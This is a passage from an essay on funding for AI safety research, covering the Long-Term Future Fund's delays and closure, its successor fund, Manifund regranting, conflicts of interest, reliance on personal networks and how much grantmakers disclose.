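EA Funds itself depended on a fiscal sponsor, a pair of charities called Effective Ventures. In 2025 it was leaving them to merge with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), and the two sides stopped legal checks and payments on new grants from 1 June to 31 July. Fund managers could still assess applications, but EA Funds (2025) warned that it would not process any request submitted after 9 May until at least 1 August. Someone who applied on 10 May therefore faced a wait of at least 83 days, even if a manager assessed the application quickly. CEA's 2025 progress report, *Building Sustainable Momentum*, says the separation took longer than planned.

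The LTFF later put registered charities first and asked all other applicants, including individuals, to allow extra time, according to EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update*, a notice on a version of its website. The same page still advertised grants as "usually granted within 21 days". No median turnaround time for 2025 or 2026 seems to be public, so it is hard to tell how far the LTFF was from that figure.

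On 11 August 2026, Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, announced its closure in *Closing the LTFF* (2026). He explained that he and the other managers had work they thought more valuable, and that other funders had moved into the area since 2017. He also blamed what he called institutional friction. Some of the grants he most wanted to make, to individuals, companies and projects close to political advocacy, created legal risk for CEA and took a disproportionate amount of time, and he found himself considering fewer of them. An unusual recipient can therefore slow down a private funder much as it would a government agency, even when the quality of the research is not in doubt.

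EA Funds replaced the LTFF with the Transformative AI Fund. Its grants typically run from $10,000 to $150,000, and individuals can apply at any time. The main change is that full-time staff run the fund, which addresses the cause Bergal described. Lundin, who heads it, declined to promise a response time until the team could meet it, and warned that the first few months would be slow. The fund plans to publish its first figures by the end of 2026.

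### Who gets to know a grantmaker

A former LTFF manager, replying to Bergal, wrote that managers with little time relied on personal networks and other people's impressions. As a result, they could easily support people from effective altruism and related circles but were much less likely to notice a good applicant from outside those circles.

Regranting depends on contacts even more openly. Neel Nanda gave $200,000 to Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, after asking it to apply. Four other regrantors added $165,000. Eight projects received more than half of the roughly $2 million that Manifund's regrantors gave in the 2025 cycle.

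Manifund replies that every grantmaker has a limited view, even a full-time one, so there should be more of them. It expects many people's first $100,000 of grants to be better than a professional's last $100,000, because people start with the opportunities they know best. It has also given budgets to some people without many connections. This should widen the search, but a mathematician who knows none of the regrantors still has to get the attention of one. Lundin's answer is to take applications from anyone and hire staff with time to read them. That addresses the former manager's complaint more directly, if the new fund can keep up with the applications.

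Close contacts also create conflicts of interest. While Bergal chaired the LTFF, she also worked at Open Philanthropy, the fund's largest known source of income. EA Funds responded by separating the two organisations. The issue arose again when the LTFF closed and its managers decided to distribute about $2.8 million of the remaining money to existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a platform founded by one of the managers, Oliver Habryka. Lightcone waived its fees, which would have been at most $140,000. A reader replied that favouritism in choosing grantees was the more important risk, since many would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader thought this was inevitable in such a small field and acceptable if everyone acknowledged it.

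Some of the same people also assess applications for several funders. Zvi Mowshowitz was an SFF recommender in 2025 and, as he writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, an evaluator for the new platform's first round. An applicant who doesn't convince him could lose a supporter at both. Assurance research faces a further difficulty because Manifund counts employees of AI companies among its best regrantors and wants some of them to fund part of their own regranting budgets. These employees know the subject well, but they might be choosing who tests their employers' products.

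Manifund's regrantors often publicly state their connections to grantees. When Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone's parent organisation, she noted that her employer was working with it. Readers can then judge the grant for themselves, but they can't stop it, and nobody else has to agree to it.

### Small sums and thin records

A grant of $6,500 might pay for a month of research, while ARIA's software contracts for Safeguarded AI run for at least 27 months. Recipients of small grants have to keep applying, and SFF requires a new application for each round. The former LTFF manager said the fund also struggled to assess new organisations with large budgets, because its part-time managers didn't have enough time.

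The funders respond that their grants help new organisations get started. Manifund's favourite example is Timaeus, an alignment research group that started with $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which won the $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculates that its stake, if treated like shares in a company, would now be worth $7.6 million, more than it has spent on regranting in total. The example shows that a small early grant can lead to a large later one. It is much weaker evidence about the research itself, because the valuation is based on what another funder chose to pay, and Manifund picked its most successful case in hindsight. Manifund is more modest about its role in Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour and had already raised $2 million elsewhere when Manifund's $335,000 arrived.

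The funders vary widely in how much they disclose. The LTFF stopped requiring detailed reports on its grants when applications overwhelmed its managers. It also never made public the grants that received 11% of the money it recommended from January 2022 to April 2023. Bergal defended both choices, saying they let the fund make more good grants, though she regretted how few reports came out. The new fund plans to leave sensitive grants out of its database but include them in its quarterly totals. Three of SFF's 12 recommenders in 2025 stayed anonymous, and its speculators can also remain anonymous.

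Manifund publishes the names of the regrantor and the recipient project, the amount and usually the regrantor's reasons. Readers can therefore learn more about why a student got $5,000 than they can learn about a multimillion-pound contract from ARIA's register.
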